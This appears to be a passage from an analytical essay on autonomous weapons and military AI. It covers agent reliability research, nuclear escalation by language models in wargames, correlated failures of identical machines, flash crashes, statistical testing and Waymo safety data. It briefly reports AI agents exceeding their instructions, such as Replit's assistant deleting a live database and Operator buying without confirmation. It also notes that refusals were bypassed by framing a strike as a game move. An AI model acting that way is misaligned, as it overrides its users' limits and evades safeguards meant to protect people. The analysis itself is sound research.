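Language models have become much more capable since 2024. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these inconsistencies have disappeared as a result, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 research tasks that required browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer service tasks such as changing a flight booking. They attempted every task five times.

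To measure consistency, the researchers calculated the following for each task and averaged the results:

*consistency = (2p − 1)²*

Here *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its users know what to expect.

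All the models had low consistency, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which should make a model pick the most likely word every time, but tiny rounding differences in the computation can still change an answer. A combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little in two years. It improved moderately in customer service tasks and hardly at all in the more open-ended research tasks, which are closer to the conditions of war.

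The newest models committed fewer violations, such as charging a customer the wrong amount, and their stated confidence matched their average success rate more closely. But they did not get reliably better at telling which tasks they had failed, and on the research tasks some of them were worse at this. A robot that holds fire when its confidence is low needs this ability. The agents coped well with broken tools but could fail when someone rephrased an instruction, which matters in military use because officers phrase orders differently.

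These scores show that an army cannot infer a model's reliability from a high average, though they come from office tasks and don't measure how an agent would perform in battle. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person can catch its errors, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

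In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split models' errors into bias and variance, as in the example of the officers counting civilians, and calculated what share came from variance. In that example, variance made up 16 of the officers' total error of 17, or 94 percent, and none of the error of the machine that always answered 9.

The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, usually collected at least 30 answers per question from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. They tested the models on science, programming tasks and safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Harder questions require longer reasoning, but difficulty did not fully explain the result. When the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question, the longer ones were about as accurate, but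 their errors varied more.

In a test of one family of models, the larger models were more consistent on easy questions. Their errors on the hardest questions tended to be more scattered, although that trend was uncertain. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A staff can reduce scattered errors by comparing several draft plans, but not if an agent has already carried out the first one.

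Agents in everyday use have also gone beyond their instructions. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and that OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A commander would want to know beforehand whether a military agent will stay within its orders.

### Pressure, framing and fear

Language models may also complicate the premise that machines do not have fear, anger or fatigue. A model can write what a frightened person would write without feeling fear, because it learned partly from the writing of frightened people. If pressure changes its decisions as it changes a soldier's, an army gains little from the model's lack of feeling.

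GPT-5.2 escalated much further in Payne's games when it faced a deadline. Without one, it typically went no further than displaying its nuclear forces, and it lost all four of its games against other models. When a deadline was approaching, it used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in every game, and it won six out of eight. In one game it was restrained for most of 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

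The change could be a sensible response to the rules, since a player who will lose for good at the deadline has reason to take risks near the end. In a person, it might instead be a sign of panic. The deadlines also came with different stories, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Payne thinks the model's training made it reluctant to escalate, and that the threat of certain defeat overcame this reluctance.

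Jensen and colleagues tested framing more directly by adding sentences to otherwise identical questions. One sentence said that the country's survival was in danger, and another raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together they increased nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and had no clear effect on the other five models. The country being advised had a larger effect, with models recommending a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. That gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and a threat to a country's survival is a relevant fact as well as a frightening one, so neither result proves that the models reacted emotionally.

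A change in a model's recommendation is harder to defend when it comes from the language of the question. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same imaginary conflict over a resource called oranium. The models played only the tenth round, so the earlier history was identical and only the language differed. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This may be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, but an army would hardly want the choice of language to decide whether a model recommends a nuclear strike.

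Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A safeguard that depends on how people describe a decision is easy to get around, even by accident.

This evidence does not contradict the literal premise, since none of it shows that a model feels fear. But it does show that some models' recommendations change with pressure and with how the situation is presented, which is part of what people dislike about human judgment. None of these experiments tested anger, for example by insulting a model or telling it that the enemy had killed its comrades. A target recogniser that only receives pictures cannot react to an insult, so the premise is much more likely to hold for that kind of machine.

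The absence of fear might be the more serious problem in a nuclear crisis. Payne points out that intense fear influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and suggests that models may use nuclear weapons readily because they do not share people's horror at Hiroshima. He also suggests that people might use them too under enough pressure, and have been lucky for 80 years. His experiment had no human players, so its results cannot establish which explanation is right, but the first fits Salinas's point that fear limits violence.

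### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes language models, publicly objected to giving them the final decision, saying that current AI is "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. It was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the contract under which the military used its models. According to ARI, Anthropic wanted to keep certain safety limits, while the Pentagon wanted the models' full capabilities without those limits. In March Anthropic sued the Trump administration.

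The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's claim was about how well the machines work, which bears on the premise that they prevent more wrongful harm than they cause. The Pentagon's position, on this account, was about who may set limits on a military tool. An official could agree with Anthropic about today's models and still reject a supplier's right to decide how the armed forces use them.

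Anthropic's opinion deserves some weight because the company knows its own models well and risked losing a customer over it. But the company also has a reputation for safety to protect. "Reliable enough" also has to be judged against a standard, and Heller's relational standard would require comparing AI with soldiers in a particular situation, which a general statement about current AI does not do. The results on consistency support the company's caution, though they come from ordinary office work and games.

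The reported use of Claude in Iran is consistent with Anthropic's objection, since a model inside Maven can help people find targets without firing at them. That distinction protects civilians only if people actually check the model's recommendations. ARI says the operations against Iran produced targeting errors, though it does not establish that a language model caused them. It also says it remains unclear whether analysts have the capacity to assess the system's recommendations.

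### Whether a machine could be more compassionate

Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, take nearly the opposite view from Anthropic. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they argue that armies will probably have to let machines make lethal decisions. The title comes from an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which two women have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they start eating the chocolates and hiding them in their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

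Hill and Gerras expect officers to behave similarly when AI produces targets faster than people can assess them. They predict that officers will approve recommendations in bundles, accept whatever the machine proposes, or secretly change its settings so that fewer decisions reach them. The army will still claim that a person is in control, although the machine is in effect deciding. This account of human unreliability is plausible and fits the reports of 20-second approvals with Lavender. But the machine's pace causes these failures, so an army could also prevent them by slowing the machine down or limiting how many targets it proposes. Hill and Gerras reply that an army that does this may lose to a faster enemy.

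The article's introduction raises the nuclear case and asks whether an AI "programmed to prioritize minimizing human risk" might decide more compassionately than a leader advised by AI. The conclusion makes a similar claim about military decisions in general. The article supports this claim with research in which people judged job applicants to be less human, for example less capable of complex emotions, when an algorithm rather than a person had selected them. If this also happens in war, a commander may care less about people whom software has put on a list.

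That would be a reason to worry about combining people with AI, and it resembles Renic and Schwarz's warning about dehumanisation. It is not evidence that a machine deciding alone would be kinder. The compassionate machine depends on the assumption that someone has successfully designed it to care about risks to people, which is the difficult part. In Payne's games the models never offered a concession, though nobody had built them to minimise deaths.

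The argument from speed is also weaker in some nuclear crises than in a fight between drone swarms. A leader warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes to decide, but in the Cuban missile crisis the recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers alone lasted 43 hours, which gave them time to change their minds. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. They warn that a language model could still influence such a decision through the options and assessments it gives a leader.

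## Shared errors and interacting machines

When an army gives every headquarters the same language model, or every checkpoint the same robot, the copies make the same mistakes together because they run the same software. These *shared errors* can make a disaster much more likely even if the average number of wrongful engagements stays the same.

### A thousand checkpoints

Suppose a thousand sentries at separate checkpoints each decide whether to fire on one car each night, and each has a 1 percent chance of a wrongful engagement. On average, they will wrongly fire on 10 cars a night. If their errors are independent, meaning that one sentry's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely, the standard deviation is about 3. Most nights would have between 7 and 13 wrongful engagements, and fewer than one night in 500 would have more than 20.

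Suppose robots with identical software replace the sentries. The software has one fault, and on any night there is a 1 percent chance that something sets it off in every robot at once. The robots make no mistakes on 99 nights out of 100, and on the remaining night all thousand fire on a harmless car. The average is still 10 mistakes a night, but the standard deviation is about 99.

Most real cases lie between these two. For *n* decisions, each with a chance *p* of error, the general formula is:

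*variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]*

Here *r* is the correlation between any two errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors that always occur together. Each decision contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each pair of decisions adds 2*rp*(1 − *p*). A thousand decisions form almost half a million pairs, so even a weak correlation greatly increases the variance.

| Correlation *r* | If one errs, the chance that another does too | Standard deviation |
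|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 32 |
| 1 | 100% | 99 |

All four rows carry the same 1 percent risk for the driver of any one car. The spread matters because harm can grow faster than the number of mistakes. A region's hospitals may cope with ten shootings in a night but not with a thousand, and a neighbouring country may forgive ten attacks on its citizens but treat a thousand as the start of a war. Heller's relational standard compares machines with soldiers in one combat situation at a time, so the robot could meet it at each of the thousand checkpoints even if there were a chance of all of them failing on the same night.

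### Whether soldiers err independently

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, considers this the key difference between people and autonomous weapons. He writes that people's mistakes tend to be "idiosyncratic" and that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same one. He concludes that even if an autonomous weapon fails less often than one under human control, a whole fleet failing together could be catastrophic.

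Soldiers are less independent than this suggests. If an intelligence report warns of bombers in white pickups, sentries at all thousand checkpoints will suspect white pickups. They also share rules of engagement, training and the habits of their units, and in Vietnam many units faced the same pressure to report enemy dead. If, when one sentry errs, the chance that another errs is 2 percent instead of 1, the standard deviation is already 10. An order to shoot at every car after dark could make soldiers err together almost as completely as a software fault would, except that some would hesitate or refuse.

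Machines do not always err together, even when they run the same model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises an argument by Kleinberg and Raghavan that when institutions all use the same model, their errors become perfectly correlated. That is true if every copy judges the same case, as when a thousand employers use one program to assess the same applicant. But a thousand robots each look at a different car. If they all mistake a certain roof rack for a weapon, and 1 percent of cars have that rack, their errors will be scattered almost as randomly as those of independent sentries.

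For a fleet to fail all at once, its machines must share a trigger as well as a fault. Scharre gives an example based on a retired general's remarks on television. Eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The engineers knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed its effect on the software. A software update, a change of season or a move to a new country could also trigger a fault in every robot.

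### Whether different software would help

An army could reduce this risk by buying robots with different software. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so this is possible in principle. In practice, however, separately built programs often share errors too.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two experiments. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five AI coding agents, using 23 models, write 48 versions of a program from a specification for launching interceptor missiles. Many of the versions failed in the same places. Nogueira and colleagues tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems and let five programs at a time decide by majority vote. Voting brought less than half the improvement it would have if the programs' errors had been independent.

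Shared errors can remove much of the benefit of having programs vote. If five independent programs each err in 1 percent of cases, at least three of them will be wrong in only about 1 case in 100,000. If shared errors eliminate more than half of that reduction in the error rate, the vote will be wrong in more than 1 case in 200.

Language models show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore warns that counting a system's suppliers may overstate its diversity.

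None of these studies tested weapons that recognise targets. A camera and a radar may fail more independently than two programs that read the same picture. An army would have to measure this by running the systems on the same difficult cases and counting how often they fail together.

### Repairing every copy at once

Identical software also has a great advantage, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every robot. A general who learns that sentries misread frightened drivers' gestures has to retrain every sentry, and some will forget the training.

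Over a long campaign, this advantage could outweigh the danger of a shared error. Suppose the robots stay at their thousand checkpoints for 100 nights. The fault has about a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once. If engineers repair it completely after the first bad night, the expected total is about 630 wrongful engagements, compared with 1,000 for sentries who never improve. The robots do better on average because their error is too conspicuous to overlook. But all their mistakes fall on one night, and the calculation assumes that the repair works and introduces no new fault, which would also reach every copy.

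Many faults would be less obvious. If the robot at each post checks 50 cars a night and wrongly fires on 2 percent of them, each post will report about one shooting a night, which looks like an ordinary mistake until someone compares the reports from all thousand posts. The robot's log may record the person killed as an attacker. Scharre points out that after the Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in 2003, the system had no way to identify what it had hit.

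Finding the cause can take hours even when people are watching. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open, because its indicator light had also failed. In a war, investigators may be unable to reach the site, and a weapon without a radio link cannot receive an update until it returns.

Armies may also leave a known fault unfixed. Scharre quotes a Pentagon task force on the equipment that should have identified the British Tornado as friendly. The equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, yet the problem "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix".

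How much damage a fault does before anyone corrects it depends partly on the weapon's design. Scharre compares three weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars, and so could all have the same fault:

- The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew must fire it at a known or likely target. If it hits the wrong radar, the crew can stop firing.
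- The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It may be impossible to recall, but it destroys itself in its one attack.
- A reusable autonomous drone, which was hypothetical when he wrote, could keep attacking wrong targets until it had used all its missiles.

A hundred faulty Harpies could therefore hit at most a hundred wrong targets, while a hundred drones with four missiles each could hit four hundred. An army that cannot rule out a shared fault can limit the damage by sending fewer weapons, giving each less ammunition, or sending a small group first and checking the results before it sends the rest.

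### An enemy who finds the fault

The 1 percent figure applies to a fault that appears by chance, but an enemy who learns how to trigger the fault can do so whenever he likes. A trick that deceives one robot also works on every other robot with the same software.

ARI expects this from foreign intelligence services, which have the resources to study a system, find its weaknesses and exploit them. An enemy might save a weakness for the first night of an offensive, because using it at the first checkpoint would prompt a repair. An enemy who could break into the software would not need to deceive the cameras. Scharre recounts that in 2015 two hackers showed they could take over the steering, brakes and transmission of certain cars while people were driving them. Anyone who could do the same to a fleet of armed robots could turn them against their own side.

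An enemy can also exploit soldiers' shared habits, for example by planting a second bomb to hit the rescuers who come to the first. But soldiers warn one another, and they can refuse an order that makes no sense. If someone ordered a thousand sentries by radio to fire on their own barracks, most would suspect a trick.

A designer could make a fleet harder to exploit by giving its robots slightly different thresholds for firing, because a disguise that fooled one robot might not fool the next. But the army's own commanders would also find each robot harder to predict, and drivers would be treated differently at different checkpoints, a fault people also find with human sentries.

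### Systems that react to each other

Two systems that each follow a known rule can together produce a result that neither side foresaw. Suppose two hostile countries each program their border drones to answer an approach by sending 10 percent more drones than the other side has sent. Each government considers its rule restrained and tests it thoroughly against its own drones. Then one country's patrol of ten drones strays near the border. The other country sends 11, the first answers with about 12, and after 25 such responses one formation has more than 100 drones. This would take 25 minutes if software responded every minute, but about a day if officers spent an hour on each decision, and in that time someone might telephone the other side.

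Each country could have discovered this if it had known the other's rule. But rivals do not share their software, as Scharre points out, and sharing it would make it easier to exploit. The American digital rights group EFF (2018) considered interactions between deployed military systems the greatest risk of military AI and called them "impossible to model". An army can still simulate many possible enemy rules, though it may not think of the one the enemy uses.

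Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that small failures in a complicated system combine in ways nobody anticipated. If the parts are also *tightly coupled*, so that one failure quickly causes the next, people have no time to intervene. Perrow considered some accidents inevitable in such systems, however careful their operators.

This is a good reason to expect accidents with fleets of autonomous weapons, but the word "inevitable" doesn't specify how often they would happen. Even an unlikely event will happen eventually if there are enough opportunities. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 60 Patriot batteries operated while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so even a very low chance of error per sighting could lead to a shooting. The same is true of tired soldiers at many checkpoints.

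### The flash crash of 2010

The standard example of programs interacting badly is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructs the event from records of every trade, timed to the second.

At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, that track an index of large American companies. The investor's program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts. As other buyers became scarce, these programs began to trade the same contracts back and forth. In about 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about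 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The selling program's rule treated this activity like real demand. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the rule calls for selling 900 in the next. If traders then pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 50,000, it calls for selling 4,500, even though no new buyers have appeared.

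The price fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price steadied and rose 6.4 percent in 23 minutes. Trading elsewhere remained disrupted for a while. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

Experts still disagreed about the cause of the crash years later. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause it but made it worse. *Crash Cart* (Chilton 2010), a regulator's statement, found "no one culprit" in a market that bad news from Europe had already unsettled. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with using his own programs to manipulate the market. If the cause is this hard to establish from complete records, it would be much harder to establish after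 a clash between two drone fleets, when the enemy would hold half the evidence.

### Where the comparison with war holds

Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that a "flash war" would be far worse than a flash crash. Like trading algorithms, military systems would follow rules that their rivals do not know, react faster than their supervisors, and face opponents who try to provoke them into mistakes.

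But weapons act more slowly than trading programs, which can place thousands of orders in a few seconds. A drone has to fly to its target and eventually runs out of ammunition. A flash war is therefore easier to imagine between missile batteries or hacking programs than between robot tanks. Governments can also decide that a clash between machines is not worth a war, particularly if nobody has died.

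War is more dangerous than a market in other ways. A low price attracts buyers, which helps a market recover, whereas heavy losses in war may lead both sides to send more weapons. The five-second pause worked because the exchange could impose it on every trader at once. No one has that authority in war, as Scharre emphasises. A government can order its own drones to hold fire, but the enemy's drones may destroy them during the pause.

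Each side can still build in limits that do not depend on the enemy's cooperation. A side could let a drone fire once in self-defence and then require a person's approval before it fires again, or keep the drone too far from the border to be mistaken for an attacker. Such limits would weaken the defence against a real attack, so commanders may remove them in a crisis, when an accident would do the most harm.

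### Exercises and a false alarm

RAND examined such a crisis in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players signalled their resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempts to de-escalate. One exploratory game cannot show how often such escalation would happen, and its outcome reflects what the players and organisers believed such weapons would do.

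Newer experiments have mostly examined advice to leaders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) presents the simulation by Rivera and colleagues as a case of escalation between interacting systems. But in that simulation, as in Payne's nuclear games, language models played national leaders in written rounds, so the results provide little evidence about drone swarms that react to each other within seconds. The argument that a flash war could break out between such swarms still depends more on reasoning than on tests.

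*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on a nuclear crisis will depend fundamentally on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure its submarines will survive can wait for better information. A government that fears losing its whole arsenal has a reason to automate its response, which makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

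On 26 September 1983, a new warning system reported to the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov that the United States had launched five missiles. His instructions were to pass the report on. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. The system's satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

Scharre uses the incident to argue for keeping a person between a warning and the response. A program could have contained a rule to distrust small attacks, but only if someone had thought of it. It is uncertain what Petrov's superiors would have done with the warning, and another officer on duty that night might have followed the instructions. But replacing the officers' judgment with identical software at every warning post would have removed the chance that one post would disagree with the rest.

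## Showing that a machine does better than a soldier

Under Heller's relational standard, a state that wants to post the robot at the checkpoint must show that the robot obeys the law there at least as well as soldiers do. Before testing it, someone has to decide which soldiers to compare it with, and that choice can determine the result.

In the sentry example, the soldiers wrongly fire on 20 cars a year, 8 times because of emotion or fatigue, and the robots would wrongly fire on 17. If the army prevented all 8 of those mistakes by relieving sentries before they were exhausted and keeping recently bereaved soldiers away from the road, the sentries would make 12 mistakes, fewer than the robots. In the same example, sentries who had the robot's sensors and a veto made only 10.

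A robot should be compared with what the army would do without it. If the army would really keep posting exhausted sentries, then they are the right baseline. Heller has good reason to complain that critics compare machines with imaginary soldiers. But an army that can afford a robot and the specialists to maintain it can probably afford a second sentry to let the first one rest, and it should not be able to justify the robot by neglecting its soldiers.

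If a robot outperforms a sentry because it has radar and he has only his eyes, the test shows the value of radar. To find out whether taking the decision away from him helps, the army has to give him the same radar picture and software labels as the robot and see which of them makes fewer mistakes.

### Missing statistics on soldiers

Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, doubts that anyone can currently compare the targeting errors of AI with those of humans, because statistics on human errors are lacking. States have also not agreed on how many errors are too many, or even on whether a weapon that errs half the time would be unlawful in itself. Bo points to medicine, where people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from other people.

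Heller calls the lack of statistics a legitimate concern, but he answers that psychologists have learned a good deal about how likely soldiers are to make mistakes in combat, even though they cannot recreate mortal danger. He adds that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot, and that accuracy matters because a soldier who correctly identifies a gunman can still hit a woman standing behind the gunman.

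The experiments show that fear and fatigue make decisions worse, but they don't measure how often soldiers make mistakes in war. The tired infantrymen on the firing range decided wrongly 48 percent of the time because the researchers had given them 0.6 seconds and a deliberately difficult task, so the figure can't be applied to tired sentries facing harmless drivers. Even perfect statistics on shooting accuracy would leave out the infantrymen's mistakes in choosing targets, because fatigue did not spoil their aim.

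Investigations of real incidents don't establish how often people make mistakes either. In April 1994, American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One government investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the disaster. It describes one failure in unusual detail, but calculating an error rate also requires knowing how many aircraft pilots identified correctly on other days. The figures on civilian casualties in Afghanistan have the same limitation, because they don't include the times soldiers correctly identified a civilian and held their fire.

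An army could collect these numbers by recording every car that comes to a checkpoint and what the sentry did, then finding out who was in the cars he fired on. Bo's objection therefore shows only that a state cannot make the comparison with what armies have published so far. Since Heller puts the burden of proof on the state, the missing numbers count against using the weapon.

### People with machines

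Bo would rather ask how well people and machines work together, and how each affects the other's mistakes. Heller replies that some poorer states will replace soldiers with machines. He adds that an army should keep a person in the loop only if it cannot trust the weapon.

But a person's veto may be useful even when the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person. Suppose the robot wrongly proposes to fire on 17 cars, and a sentry who can only veto its shots prevents 7 of those shootings. He might make more mistakes than the robot if he worked alone, but his veto cannot add a wrongful shooting as long as the robot behaves the same with him there. It can cause delays, and it can let an attacker through if he wrongly distrusts the robot. Whether to remove him depends on how the harm from delays and missed attackers compares with the harm from the 7 wrongful shootings he prevents, and a test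 of the robot against a lone sentry measures neither.

A better test could follow Wood's proposal in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* and compare people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones. An army could assign a robot and its crew to some checkpoints and a team of sentries with the same budget to others, then count the wrongful engagements at each.

This method would also count mistakes that a test of the machine alone leaves out. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers did not catch the error. The strike would have counted as a success in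 a test of the bombs alone, because they hit the coordinates they were given.

### The rule of three

Suppose the army has settled on a baseline and tests the robot with harmless cars. The robot doesn't fire on any of them. How much this proves depends on the number of cars.

Let *p* be the share of harmless cars on which the robot would wrongly fire. The chance that it lets one such car pass is 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, the chance that it lets *n* cars pass in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians usually work with 95 percent confidence, so they look for the error rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

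*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3/n*

By the rule of three, if a robot encounters 3,000 harmless cars and fires at none of them, the army can be 95 percent confident that the robot's rate of wrongful engagement is below 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. After only 300 such cars, it can claim a rate below 1 in 100. If the robot makes one mistake, the army needs about 4,700 cars to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, and if it makes two, about 6,300.

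If 50 cars pass a checkpoint each night, a trial with 3,000 cars would take 60 nights. The army cannot let an untested robot fire at real drivers, but it could post the robot beside the sentry with its gun disconnected and record when it would have fired. This is feasible on a quiet road. However, drivers would still be reacting to the sentry, so the trial would miss anything they do differently when they face an armed robot with no sentry present.

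The cars also have to be a fair sample of those the robot will meet. Three thousand simulated cars that differ only in colour may amount to little more than one real test. If a software update changes the robot's behaviour, the old trials no longer apply. The army also has to include attackers and count how many get through, because otherwise a robot that never fires would get a perfect score.

The rate at which soldiers wrongly fire is just as hard to estimate precisely. If sentries fire on 5 of 1,000 harmless cars, the best estimate is 0.5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16 to 1.2 percent.

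### When a good test result misleads

The requirement to sample the conditions of use is the hardest to meet, and the comparison with soldiers depends heavily on it. Suppose the robot errs in 0.1 percent of cases in tested conditions and 5 percent outside them, while soldiers err in 0.5 percent of cases overall. On the test range, the robot errs only a fifth as often as soldiers do.

Now suppose that 10 percent of the cases at the checkpoint fall outside the tested conditions. The robot's overall rate is:

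*0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%*

That is worse than the soldiers' rate. The unfamiliar tenth of the cases produces about 85 percent of the robot's wrongful engagements.

| Cases outside tested conditions | Robot's overall error rate | Soldiers' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| 5% | 0.35% | 0.50% |
| 8% | 0.49% | 0.50% |
| 10% | 0.59% | 0.50% |
| 20% | 1.08% | 0.50% |

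The robot and the soldier perform equally well when about 8 percent of cases fall outside the conditions the robot was tested in. The actual share depends on the road, the season and the enemy, so engineers cannot find it by studying the robot. An enemy who wants the robot to fail will also try to increase it.

The army needs 600 trials without an error to show, by the rule of three, that the robot errs in less than 0.5 percent of cases. If the army takes all 600 from the tested conditions, this robot has a 55 percent chance of making no errors, even though it does worse than the soldiers at the checkpoint. If the army draws them at random from the cars that actually come down the road, the chance falls to about 3 percent. Random sampling also doesn't require anyone to know in advance which cases are strange.

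Heller would object that soldiers also do worse in situations they have never met. If soldiers err in 0.5 percent of familiar cases and in more than 1.4 percent of unfamiliar ones, they do worse than the robot even when a tenth of the cases are unfamiliar. But showing this requires measuring how soldiers perform in unfamiliar situations, which nobody has done in combat.

The army could also keep the robot away from unfamiliar cases. If the robot recognised half of them and held its fire, its rate would fall from 0.59 to 0.34 percent, well below the soldiers' rate. Restricting it to a road that few civilians use might have a similar effect. The army therefore has more to gain from controlling where the robot operates than from improving its score on the test range, because a perfect score would only reduce the overall rate to 0.5 percent.

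### What self-driving cars have shown

Researchers have already compared machines with people at another dangerous task, driving. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, this peer-reviewed study found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians.

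The study came from Waymo itself, so an independent check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group that insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, it reports 64 crashes serious enough that people would normally tell the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places.

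Waymo's own newer figures, in *Safety Impact*, cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars had 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the rates were 0.01 for the cars and 0.21 for human drivers.

In Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which the page lists as a 100 percent reduction. But by the rule of three, the upper bound on their rate is 3 divided by 8.6, or about 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record is therefore not yet enough to show that the cars are better than people there. In Los Angeles they drove 67.1 million miles without such a crash, so the upper bound is about 0.04, far below the human rate of 0.15.

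The choice of baseline matters for cars too. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted, so these results do not show how the cars would compare with an attentive driver. A study of insurance claims came closer to giving the human the same equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the driving population as a whole, and 90 percent fewer than people driving new cars with modern assistance systems. By these figures, the newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than average, but Waymo's lead was so large that the stricter baseline hardly changed the result.

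These figures are strong evidence that a machine can outperform people among unpredictable strangers. A street in San Francisco is an open environment, with cyclists, drunks and children chasing footballs. The results also support the argument from human weakness, since the cars don't get tired or distracted.

### The limits of the comparison with cars

The results apply to the streets where the cars drove. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and half of the company's crashes in the institute's study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Low-speed crashes do less harm. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing, its crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had driven too few miles there to prove much, but an average over several cities can hide a place where the machine is no better.

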